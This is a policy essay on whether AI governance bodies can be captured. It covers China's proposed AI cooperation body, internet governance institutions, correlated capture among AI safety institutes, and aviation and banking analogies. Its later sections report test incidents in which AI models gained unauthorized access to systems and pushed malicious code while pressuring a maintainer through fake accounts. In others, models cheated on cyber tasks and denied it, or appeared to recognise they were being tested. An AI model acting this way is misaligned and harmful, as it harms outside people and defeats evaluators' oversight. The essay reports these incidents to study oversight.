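China has started its own organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman saying China would keep working to bring the organization into operation.

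The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and many African and Asian countries (The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). None of them is a Western country, according to India's World. A council will make decisions and a secretariat will carry them out (SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*).

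China proposed the organization, hosts it and has by far the strongest AI industry among its members, so it would start with several sources of influence. Hosting matters because the host decides who may enter the country. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the UN General Assembly had to move its debate from New York to Geneva.

The World AI Cooperation Organization has little regulatory power to capture for now. Its priorities are training, technical cooperation and matching countries' needs with suppliers, and Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) reports that membership will not place unnecessary limits on anyone's AI development. Its mandate also covers technical standards, where Chinese influence could matter more if members adopted the standards as law. The organization could also make forum shopping easier by giving governments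 an alternative to a stricter body.

### Pressure on a network

A dominant state can put pressure on a network's members one at a time, even though the network has no secretary-general to replace and no common budget to cut. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, which fell mainly on American technology companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later. A dominant state can also threaten national and regional regulators personally. That December, the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the country.

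Larger members can resist for longer, though the postponed Google fine suggests that even the European Commission takes American retaliation into account. A state that wants its developer's model released has to overcome each refusal under an all-approval rule, but can provide the approval itself under a one-approval rule.

The state that hosts the laboratories has a further advantage under either arrangement, because it can decide who sees an unreleased model. The US government could use export controls to stop American developers from sharing model weights with foreign testers, whether they worked for a global agency or for a national institute in London or Tokyo. A country with a large market could respond by banning sales of the finished model, but it would be deciding with much less information.

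This advantage is weaker when developers publish their weights, as several leading Chinese companies do. Foreign testers can then examine a model without Beijing's permission, but only after its public release.

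## Is the internet's way of sharing authority safer from capture than a UN agency?

Governments have argued for more than 20 years over whether the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that already sets technical standards for telecommunications, should have more authority over the internet. Separate bodies manage the internet's names, addresses and technical rules through multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments all help make the rules. Neither arrangement was designed to restrain a dangerous technology, but supporters of a network of bodies to oversee AI often cite the internet as proof that such a network can work.

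### How each body decides and who pays

Each of the ITU's 194 member states has one vote, however much it pays. Governments meet every four years at a plenipotentiary conference, which sets the agency's mandate and budget. According to the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026), companies and campaigners can attend only as observers, with no vote and few chances to speak. They have more influence at the agency's technical meetings, where company engineers help draft standards.

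The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Governments advise its board, which can reject their consensus advice only with at least 60% of its votes.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes protocols, the rules that let different networks exchange data, and adopting them is voluntary. It has no formal members and takes no votes. Anyone can join a discussion, and the chair judges whether the group has reached "rough consensus", meaning it has dealt properly with objections even if some people still disagree.

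| Body | Who makes the decisions | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| ITU | Governments, with one vote each, though they usually seek consensus | Governments, at a level each chooses, plus fees from companies |
| ICANN | A board with 16 voting members, half of them chosen by a nominating committee | Companies that run or sell domain names |
| IETF | Whoever takes part, by rough consensus | The Internet Society, meeting fees and corporate sponsors |
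| Five regional address registries | Open policy forums, with boards that members elect | Network operators in each region |

The internet bodies share authority by dividing tasks. Each is the only body doing its job, so a company that dislikes an ICANN decision cannot turn to another body with the same role. This arrangement resembles a set of narrow central bodies more than a network of national regulators that all examine the same product. It fits Laffont and Martimort's argument for separating tasks better than it fits the argument for many parallel overseers.

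### Two rival fears

Supporters of the multistakeholder bodies fear that governments, above all Russia and China, would use the ITU to control what people see online and how the network operates. The Internet Society warns that some proposals could break up the global internet and give the ITU centralized control over routing and addressing. Alexander describes a contest between bottom-up cooperation, which the United States and its allies wanted to keep, and top-down government control.

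Russia, China and many developing countries fear the opposite, that the existing bodies serve the United States and large companies. ICANN is a California corporation, and engineers can attend IETF meetings more easily if an employer pays. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a bloc of mostly former Soviet states that includes Russia, made a related complaint in the ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026). It objected that some countries make closed technology agreements among themselves while abandoning similar work at the ITU, which leaves developing countries with no treaty they can join.

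Neither side in this debate is neutral. Russia and China already censor the internet at home, and the Internet Society gets most of its income from the .org domain, which it holds under a contract with ICANN.

### The split in Dubai

In December 2012 governments met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on services such as cross-border phone calls. Russia, China and several Arab states backed a draft that would have given governments equal rights to manage internet names and addresses. They withdrew it within days, after it leaked and other governments objected.

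The final treaty included a statement that it did not cover the content of communications. But it also included new articles on network security and bulk email, and a non-binding resolution encouraged a larger role for the ITU in internet matters. The United States and its allies argued that a government can't filter unwanted email without examining its content, and that governments could use the new articles to justify censorship.

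Of the 144 states entitled to sign, 89 did. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so the other 55 continued under the 1988 version, and both versions are still in force. Some members of the ITU expert group saw no practical problem with this, while others thought it damaged the agency's image.

The Dubai conference gives some support to the first fear, because several governments clearly tried to extend the ITU's authority to internet names and addresses. They had much less success changing how the internet works. Voting by country let them shape a text but not impose it on the states where most of the large internet companies were based. An AI treaty would probably have the same limit, so the United States could refuse a good rule as easily as one written by a captured majority.

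Companies were active on both sides. European telephone operators wanted rules that would make content providers such as Google pay for the traffic they sent. Google ran a public petition against giving governments more control. Both had money at stake, though each could describe its position as a defense of the public.

### After the United States gave up its contract

Until 2016 ICANN did some of its most important work under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which had to approve changes to the master list of top-level domains, such as .com and .fr. The department sometimes used its position, as in 2005, when it asked ICANN to delay .xxx, a domain for pornography, after thousands of Americans complained. ICANN rejected the domain in 2007 and approved it only in 2011, after an independent panel criticized the rejection. Other governments had also objected to .xxx, so American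 pressure explains only part of the delay.

The US government announced in 2014 that it would give up the contract, nine months after Edward Snowden exposed its mass surveillance. ICANN's participants then gained new powers to reject the organization's budget and remove its directors. Senator Ted Cruz and other opponents warned that Russia and China would gain control, but this hasn't happened. Alexander, who managed the transition for the government, writes that the change weakened the accusation that Washington controlled the internet.

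ICANN's refusal of a Ukrainian request in 2022 is better evidence of its independence, because the request came from outside the organization. Days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to disable Russia's domains. ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral, and the European address registry turned down a similar request. An organization that served Western governments would have been tempted to agree, though the US government had not publicly asked it to.

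In 2014 the IETF also declared mass surveillance a technical attack that protocol designers should work to counter, a position American intelligence agencies are unlikely to have welcomed.

The US government still has some influence. American sanctions apply to ICANN, and a separate agreement between the Department of Commerce and Verisign, the American company that runs .com, limits Verisign's prices.

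### Companies with money at stake

In 2018 the Department of Commerce relaxed that agreement, letting Verisign raise the wholesale price of .com names by up to 7% in four of every six years. Before the increases could take effect, ICANN had to change its own contract with Verisign, which it did in 2020 despite thousands of mostly hostile public comments. At the same time, Verisign agreed to give ICANN $20 million over five years for security work.

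ICANN replied that it was not a price regulator and left pricing to the US government. It may well have believed this. But Verisign was already its largest source of fees and gained a great deal from the decision, while each owner of a .com name lost only a little, as Olson would have predicted. If the public interest means affordable names, the decision seems to meet most of the Carpenter and Moss test. But it is unclear whether Verisign's fees caused the decision, because ICANN might have deferred to the government anyway.

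In June 2019 ICANN removed the price limit on .org, the domain most associated with charities. Five months later the Internet Society agreed to sell the nonprofit registry that ran .org to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. A former ICANN chief executive had advised Ethos. Charities protested that a firm with investors and debts to repay would raise prices or give in more easily to censors.

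ICANN blocked the sale on 30 April 2020. Two weeks earlier, California's attorney general, whose office supervises nonprofit corporations in the state, had urged it to do so. The protests mattered too, but the strongest pressure came from a public official with legal power over ICANN. Critics who want ICANN to leave American jurisdiction would have to replace that legal oversight. The seller had a conflict of interest despite its good intentions, even though it provides much of the IETF's money and campaigns for the multistakeholder model.

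AFRINIC, the African address registry, is a smaller body and proved easier to disable. It had assigned more than six million internet addresses to the company Cloud Innovation. In 2021 it moved to take them back, arguing that the company was breaking the terms of their use. The company sued in Mauritius, where AFRINIC is based, and a court temporarily froze the registry's bank accounts. Further litigation left AFRINIC without a working board from 2022 until an election in September 2025. The registry had annulled an earlier election over disputed votes.

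Cloud Innovation said it was defending its contractual rights, and going to court is not capture. But the addresses were worth well over $100 million at the time, many times the registry's annual budget, so the company could afford to litigate for much longer than the registry could. The other four registries kept working, as supporters of distributed authority would expect, but African networks had no other registry to use.

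### Who writes the internet's protocols

The IETF looks very open to capture by large companies because its participants mostly work for them. In a 2021 study of its published documents, Stephen McQuistin and colleagues found that the ten most common employers, including Cisco, Huawei and Google, accounted for roughly a third of recent authors. Huawei employed almost none of the authors before 2005 and close to a tenth by the late 2010s.

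Leadership of the IETF is spread more evenly among employers. In 2025 no employer had more than two of the roughly 15 seats on the steering group, which approves standards and appoints the chairs who judge consensus. The selection method helps, because ten people drawn by lot from a pool of experienced volunteers choose the leaders, and no more than two of the ten can have the same main employer.

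If one company employed 40% of a large pool of volunteers, an unrestricted draw would give it at least six of the ten places about 17% of the time. With the limit, it could never have more than two. Several companies with the same interests could still combine their places, and consultants may have undisclosed clients.

A large company can also gain influence by deploying a technology before proposing it as a standard. Google designed QUIC, a faster way of moving web traffic, and was using it in its own browser and servers before bringing it to the IETF. Engineers from many companies then spent about five years changing the design, and replaced Google's encryption method with a standard one. This was not capture, because although Google set the agenda, users got a faster and more secure web.

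The IETF publishes its drafts and mailing lists, so anyone can trace who asked for a change. This is difficult at ISO and, for many documents, at the ITU. Open records make a company's influence on a standard much easier to prove, though they don't prevent it.

### New IP and the disputes of 2026

Companies and governments can also work together. In 2019 Huawei and Chinese state-owned telephone companies, with support from China's industry ministry, asked the ITU to study New IP, a proposed replacement for the internet's basic protocol. Huawei argued that future uses such as holographic calls would need a better design. Critics feared that New IP would make it easier for operators to identify users and cut them off. The IETF replied that it saw no evidence that the existing protocols couldn't be adapted.

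Huawei already had many engineers at the IETF, so taking New IP to the ITU looks like forum shopping, though the company said the work was at an early research stage. The ITU's members did not adopt New IP, but parts of it returned under other names, so its opponents had to keep attending meetings to stop them.

That effort continued at the ITU's 2024 standards assembly. The DNS Research Federation found the outcome surprisingly good for supporters of the global internet, though they had to fight off several objectionable proposals. It also warned that the ITU was now well placed to set standards for emerging technologies and might duplicate work being done elsewhere.

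Supporters of the multistakeholder model had a clearer success in December 2025, when the UN finished the 20-year review of its program on the information society. *From Commitments to Practice* (Gahnberg, 2026) describes how the review reaffirmed the model and made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. The forum hosts discussions but can't make binding decisions, so the review's outcome mattered mainly because governments did not move authority to a UN agency.

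The old treaty dispute came up again before the ITU's conference in Doha in November 2026. Resolution 146 governs how the agency reviews the telecommunication regulations, and an expert group had worked on that review since 2023. The group considered four options: stop the discussion, pause it until members agreed, appoint another group, or hold a new treaty conference. It could not agree on any of them.

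The members disagreed about whether anyone used the treaty. A survey in one region found no operators relying on it, but a survey in another found operators citing it in contracts. The RCC wanted a new conference. Two Russian telephone companies, MegaFon and Rostelecom, joined Belarus, Tajikistan and the RCC's executive committee in a paper on the next steps, so company and government interests overlapped on this side too.

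A group of African countries submitted their own amendment to Resolution 146 two days before the Doha meeting opened, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Other proposals concerned internet identifiers, the names and addresses that ICANN and the registries manage. The Internet Society opposed a new treaty conference and any wider ITU role in managing identifiers.

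The ITU has not said publicly how these disputes ended. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, the agency's closing announcement of 27 November does not give the outcome on Resolution 146 or on identifiers, and only authorized users can open the provisional Final Acts, the conference's formal decisions. A new treaty conference would be hard to keep quiet for long, so the governments probably put the question off again, but that is a guess.

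The conference was at least less divided than the one in Dubai. Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, describes agreement among the 179 participating states, and 158 of them (88%) signed the Final Acts. In Dubai, 62% of the states entitled to sign did so. The comparison is rough because the documents differ and a state may fail to sign because its delegates lack the right papers. A week before the conference ended, Alexander thought that open battles over the internet were fading and that the United States had largely prevailed.

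The ITU's members also made AI standards for security and interoperability a priority for the next four years. If governments wrote those standards into law, the agency would have some authority over AI without a new treaty.

Since 2012, the multistakeholder bodies have resisted capture by governments fairly well. Attempts to move their work to the ITU have mostly failed, and ICANN has stayed independent since the US contract ended. The bodies have resisted companies less well, especially where one firm had much more to gain than anyone else and the overseer was small or depended on that firm's fees.

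### Would the same approach work for AI?

Konstantinos Komaitis, a former policy director at the Internet Society, argues that the internet's way of sharing authority would be safer from capture than a UN agency in some respects. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) responds to the call led by Finland and Norway for control of frontier models. Komaitis considers the call's demands for mandatory testing and independent evaluation essential, but has doubts about the international institution it proposes.

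The argument starts with information capture, because too few public institutions can test what the leading companies build. Komaitis would build expertise in many countries and then connect it. An institute in Nairobi, for example, might notice risks involving local languages that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss.

The institutes would need common testing standards, secure ways to share sensitive findings, controlled access to models, and accreditation to show that they can handle frontier systems safely. Komaitis wants to stop any single actor from controlling the knowledge needed to govern AI, but doesn't ask for every group to have an equal seat.

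The main precedent is the network of internet security response teams. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, disrupted much of the early internet. A coordination center opened in response, but it didn't become a world authority. Separate teams formed in many countries and industries, and in 1990 they created a forum, called FIRST, to share information. These teams are a closer match for AI safety institutes than ICANN or the IETF, because many of them do similar work in parallel.

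Komaitis accepts that AI has "a far more concentrated architecture" than the internet, which weakens the comparison considerably. The internet is made up of more than 70,000 separately run networks, so a company that captured the IETF would still have to persuade enough of them to use its protocol. Many published standards have never caught on. In AI, the few companies that build frontier models can settle most questions by what they choose to do, and there is no large group of independent operators whose refusal would protect the public.

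Response teams share warnings because an attack on one network may soon reach the others. A developer usually has less to gain from telling an outsider about a dangerous fault in its own unreleased model, since publicity could delay the release or help a competitor. AI institutes therefore probably couldn't rely on the voluntary exchange that worked for internet security.

The internet also grew with more central help than the comparison suggests. The US government paid for much of the early network, founded the 1988 coordination center and called for the creation of a body like ICANN. Komaitis is right that nobody designed the internet's governance all at once and imposed it from above, but one state's money and authority supported it while the other bodies developed. An AI network that relied on the same state would have a sponsor with an interest in protecting its own leading AI developers.

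When many bodies each have the power to approve, compromising one can be enough, as happened in website security. Browsers accept a site's identity if any one of dozens of certificate authorities vouches for it, which is a one-approval rule. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a small Dutch authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Somebody then used one of them to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran.

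DigiNotar was hacked rather than captured, but the effect on users was the same. The makers of the main browsers remedied this by no longer trusting DigiNotar, which put it out of business within weeks. They could do so because they controlled access to users. National AI institutes lack this control unless their governments refuse to let a model be sold. Komaitis wants tests in London and Nairobi to be comparable, which would help both governments without requiring either to accept the other's approval.

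Distributed governance also didn't stop a few companies from dominating search, online advertising and cloud computing. ICANN and the IETF had no mandate to prevent it, and governments eventually turned to ordinary regulators and courts. An AI oversight network modeled on the internet's could agree on excellent technical standards and still lack the power to make a developer stop.

These objections weaken the case for wider expertise less than they weaken the case against a central body. Independent institutes could check both developers' claims and a central overseer, and could expose decisions that the overseer's own tests didn't support.

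## Can AI safety institutes that share experts and access be captured together?

AI safety institutes can check a developer, or one another, only if whatever misleads one is unlikely to mislead the rest. The earlier comparison of decision rules assumed this by treating each member's capture as independent. But real institutes often consult the same experts, depend on the same companies for access and use the same software. Capture is correlated when shared dependencies like these cause several overseers to be captured together.

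### Five overseers that count as fewer

Nuclear engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. Three pumps that each rarely fail are less safe than they look, because one flood, or one mistake in the manual that every technician follows, can stop all of them. In 1975 the engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple correction, now called the beta-factor model. It divides each component's risk of failure, p, into the risk that it fails alone and the risk, βp, that all the components fail together.

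In the same five-member network, if p = 10% and β = 30%, the shared cause has a 3% chance of capturing all five members at once. If it doesn't occur, each member still has about a 7% chance of capture for reasons of its own. The 30% is illustrative, because nobody has measured the real share for AI institutes.

Under the all-approval rule, the chance that a dangerous model gets through is now 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.07^5, or about 3%. With independent risks it was 0.001%, so the shared cause makes failure about 3,000 times as likely. Adding members hardly helps, since a network of 20 would still fail about 3% of the time. These five overseers protect the public less well than two independent ones with a 10% risk each, which would fail only 1% of the time.

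The risk under majority rule also rises, from 0.86% to about 3.3%. But under the one-approval rule it falls, from 41% to 1 − 0.97 × 0.93^5, or about 33%. The average number of captured members is the same as before, but captures now tend to happen together. A developer that needs only one friendly regulator gains nothing from having five, and all five are now more likely to be honest at the same time.

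| Decision rule | Independent risks | 30% of risk shared | All risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approval | 41% | 33% | 10% |
| Majority of five | 0.86% | 3.3% | 10% |
| All approve | 0.001% | 3% | 10% |

If the members share all their risk, they are in effect a single overseer, and the decision rule makes no difference. The 10% in the last column is still lower than the 20% assumed for the central body, but only because each member's risk was set at half the central body's. The model is also crude, since a real shared cause might affect only three of the five members.

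### What today's institutes share

The main group of AI safety institutes is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network took its new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where the United Kingdom also became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

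The network's members work out how to test models, but the network doesn't approve them, and each government decides what to do with the results. The network protects mainly because any one institute could warn of a problem that the others had missed. In this respect it works like the all-approval rule, under which shared causes of capture do the most harm.

Access to unreleased models is probably the most important thing the institutes share. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests these models. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release (MLex's *US CAISI enters pre-deployment agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the priorities of President Trump's AI Action Plan (Tom's Hardware's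 *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*).

All five companies take part voluntarily. They may supply models with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This helps testers find out what a model can do, but testers then depend on the developer for the right version of the model as well as for permission to test it.

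The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has similar arrangements. Its listed partners include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (under an agreement expanded in December 2025) and Microsoft (since May 2026). All four are also partners of the American institute, and any of them could reduce its cooperation with both at once. An institute in a smaller market, such as Kenya's, would have even less bargaining power. The British and American institutes also agreed in 2024 to share access to models, so a restriction that one accepted could easily affect the other.

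Test methods are converging too. The network finished its first guidance document at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and record what happened during a test. The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a document from the American standards agency that houses CAISI.

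In February, NIST (2026) said that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, that CAISI worked closely with industry, and that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". A government agency can properly defend its country's interests in the open. But if developers had weakened the American draft, ten institutes could have adopted the weakness without any company lobbying the other nine.

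The institutes and developers also use some of the same outside evaluators. AISI and Anthropic both asked METR, an American nonprofit, for independent reviews after their models misbehaved in tests. The security firm Irregular has published research with AISI, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results from the firm's tests of an OpenAI model.

One supplier can spread a mistake across several tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened in tests built by the same evaluation partner, which had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. That partner had not been captured, but a captured supplier could spread a bias just as widely.

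Evaluators can share bad habits without sharing a supplier. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acted outside their tests, as did models that AISI was testing. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that these accidents had different causes, but that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". All four organizations made this mistake without any company persuading them to.

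AISI recruited leaders from DeepMind in its first months, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. The 2024 agreement with the United States provided for expert transfers between the two institutes. Developers also contribute some of the research money. AISI's Alignment Project, which funds outside research, had £27 million by February 2026, and its backers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

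AISI uses developers' tools to evaluate developers' models. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an Anthropic model for AISI. They ran their simulations in a version of Petri, an auditing tool created by Anthropic, with another Anthropic model, Opus 5, as the auditor. If Opus 5 tended to overlook some kinds of misbehavior, every institute that used it would tend to overlook them too. Companies also rely on AISI's tools. AISI gives away its own testing software, Inspect, and a flaw in it could affect both companies and institutes.

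Capture could spread through these links, but they are not evidence that it has. The links are best documented between the United Kingdom and the United States, so the other eight members may have less in common with those two.

### The British institute's critical findings

Despite these ties, AISI has published findings that its partners are unlikely to have welcomed. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but a human reviewer refused the code. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

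In October, Järviniemi and colleagues reported on whether this was an isolated case. They built 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 in 8%. In a replay of the original incident, they edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to say that the maintainer was a real person, but the model kept attacking. When they also explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

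The verdict on Anthropic's newer models probably mattered most for its business. Mythos 5.1 delivered an attack in only 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But these models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore declined to attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point. This disagreement is the strongest sign of independence in the episode, because AISI was questioning good news about a partner's latest products.

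The rest of the report is weaker evidence. Anthropic published its own critical assessment the same day. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, so AISI wasn't exposing something the company denied. AISI also had a reason to focus on the model's behavior, since its own decision to leave internet access open had made the incident possible. It had admitted this in August, though, along with its lack of purpose-built monitoring.

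AISI's findings on OpenAI's models raise similar questions. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. On 1 December it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost as $168. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the models' cyber safeguards were off during the tests.

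This result was alarming, but it supported OpenAI's own rating of the model. Before AISI published, OpenAI had said that it could not rule out its "Critical" level for Astra, and it gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch. The label is for models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets by themselves. A high score can also be good publicity, since customers may want a model this capable. AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November but published about two weeks after the launch, so it is impossible to tell from the public record whether a worse result would have delayed the release.

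Such findings are stronger evidence against capture when the developer denies the problem, as a calculation with invented probabilities shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an institute is captured. An honest institute publishes a critical finding 90% of the time, and a captured one does so 50% of the time if the developer has already admitted the problem. After one such publication, the estimated chance of capture falls from 10% to about 6%. If the developer denies the problem, a captured institute might publish only 5% of the time, and the estimate would fall to about 0.6%. The Zero Energy result is closer to the first case, and the dispute over Anthropic's newer models is closer to the second.

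AISI has also criticized several companies at once. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in one set of tests had cheated on cyber tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. A finding like this makes it unlikely that AISI favors one developer. It is weaker evidence against capture by the industry as a whole, since no company looks worse than its competitors.

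Outsiders also see only what an institute publishes, so they can't count the tests a developer refused to allow or the conclusions staff softened, hoping to keep their access. AISI can switch off developers' safety filters because it is, in its words, a "trusted testing partner", and it could lose that status. Järviniemi and colleagues write that their explanation of Mythos 5's behavior rests on fairly indirect evidence because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained it. Better access alone may not solve this, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the access companies have promised leads to useful results.

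These findings come from one institute out of ten. If the other nine rely on its work, its honesty protects them too, but its capture or a mistake would mislead them all.

### How one approval of the Boeing 737 MAX became many

Aviation regulators similarly relied on one leading member. The country that designs an airliner certifies it, and other countries usually accept most of that work instead of repeating it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union's regulator accepted it the same month. The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing employees it had authorized to act on its behalf.

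The new plane had software called MCAS that could push its nose down automatically based on a single sensor. During development Boeing made the software more powerful, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know this. In a 2021 settlement with American prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. As a result, the FAA's training report left MCAS out, and most pilots around the world learned nothing about it. Brazil's regulator, however, listed MCAS among the changes pilots had to study.

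A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and regulators let the others keep flying. On 10 March 2019, a second one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The next day, China's regulator became the first major authority to ground the model, while the FAA told foreign regulators that it was still airworthy. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Australia and Singapore grounded it on 12 March, and Canada and the United States on 13 March.

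Each country could bar an airliner from its own airspace, but most national approvals repeated the American one. Boeing could therefore leave most of the world's pilots uninformed by deceiving a few officials at the FAA, without capturing dozens of regulators. In the beta-factor model, β for these regulators would be close to 100% before the crashes and much lower afterwards, when each knew about the crashes and could act without American permission.

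China was in a trade dispute with the United States, and a Chinese state-owned company was developing a competing airliner, so China was not a neutral judge. Those separate interests probably made it easier for China to disagree with the FAA, but they may also have made it slower to change its mind. The FAA cleared the redesigned plane in November 2020, while Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. A member with different interests is more likely to catch an error the others share, but also more likely to block a competitor's safe product.

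CAISI is in a similar position to the FAA, because it tests the models of its own country's companies, and most of the leading developers outside China are American. The network of institutes has no member whose government would gain from finding fault with an American model, as China's would. Chinese testers could still look for faults, but probably only after a model is released.

### One rulebook for the world's banks

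Regulators can also make the same mistake when none of them defers to another. The legal scholar Roberta Romano argues in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014) that the Basel Committee's common capital rules encouraged banks around the world to follow similar business strategies, so an error by regulators helped to cause a global crisis instead of a local one.

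The mechanism was the risk weight, a measure of how risky each type of asset is. Under the standard method in the Basel II accord, a bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to a company without a credit rating, $2.80 for $100 of home mortgages, and $1.60 for $100 of top-rated securities built from mortgages. This gave banks everywhere a reason to hold more assets with low weights. When American house prices fell and many of those securities lost their value, banks in several countries were short of capital at the same time.

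Romano partly blames the banks' lobbying, but also argues that financial markets change so fast that even honest regulators can't know in advance which rules will work, so making everyone follow the same rule is risky. Romano would let countries depart from the Basel rules if other regulators first reviewed the departure. Those regulators would then monitor its effects and withdraw permission if it increased the risk to the global financial system.

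Canada followed the Basel rules too, yet none of its large banks failed, which suggests that harmonized rules alone were not enough to cause a disaster. But Canada also limited banks' total borrowing regardless of risk weights, which the Basel rules did not then require, so its experience partly supports Romano's case for variety. American commercial banks faced a borrowing limit as well and did much worse, so the limit alone can't explain the whole difference.

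Romano's argument probably applies more strongly to AI, where testing methods are much newer than banking rules. If ten institutes use the same test for dangerous abilities and the test misses one of those abilities, they will all wrongly report that the model is safe.

### Using the same methods to check one another

Supporters of common methods have a good argument that these make capture easier to detect. If two institutes test a model differently and reach different conclusions, it is hard to tell whether one was captured, made a mistake or measured something else. If they run the same test in the same way, a suspiciously mild result stands out. AISI says that agreeing on methods should make evaluations more comparable. The network's members have also practiced together, for example in a 2025 exercise that tested AI agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information.

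Aviation also supports this reply. After the second crash, the FAA invited experts from nine foreign aviation authorities and NASA to review how it had certified the 737 MAX. They could follow the paperwork because their own systems were similar. In October 2019 they reported that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. The same review was possible in 2017, but nobody carried it out. Shared methods make it easier for regulators to check each other's work, but each regulator may also come to think that checking is unnecessary.

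The beta-factor model can show when common methods do more good than harm. Suppose mutual checking reduces each member's separate risk from 7% to 2%, but greater similarity raises the shared risk from 3% to 4%. Under the one-approval rule, the network's risk falls from 33% to about 13%. Under the all-approval rule, it rises from 3% to 4%, because nearly all the risk under that rule was already shared. Common methods are therefore most useful where one weak member could let a dangerous model through, and less useful where several institutes are needed so that one can notice what the others have missed.

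Testing AI is also difficult because a model may recognize the test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule this out for the newer Anthropic models. A developer could also train a model on a test that every institute uses. The Canadian institute has argued for being open about methods but withholding sensitive test material, partly to keep it out of training data. This would keep tests somewhat unpredictable, but if ten institutes shared the same secret questions and those questions leaked to a developer, all ten would be misled.

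Sharing conclusions is riskier than sharing methods. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models in cyber ability. The finding may well be right, but the US government had reason to welcome it. If the institutes had tested the model and published their results separately, readers could have compared them.

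## Does public attention protect a central body better than scattered ones?

Journalists, campaigners and voters can expose an overseer that favors the companies it regulates. But they can't follow every decision, so it matters whether their limited attention would protect a central body better than a network.

### Why business does better out of sight

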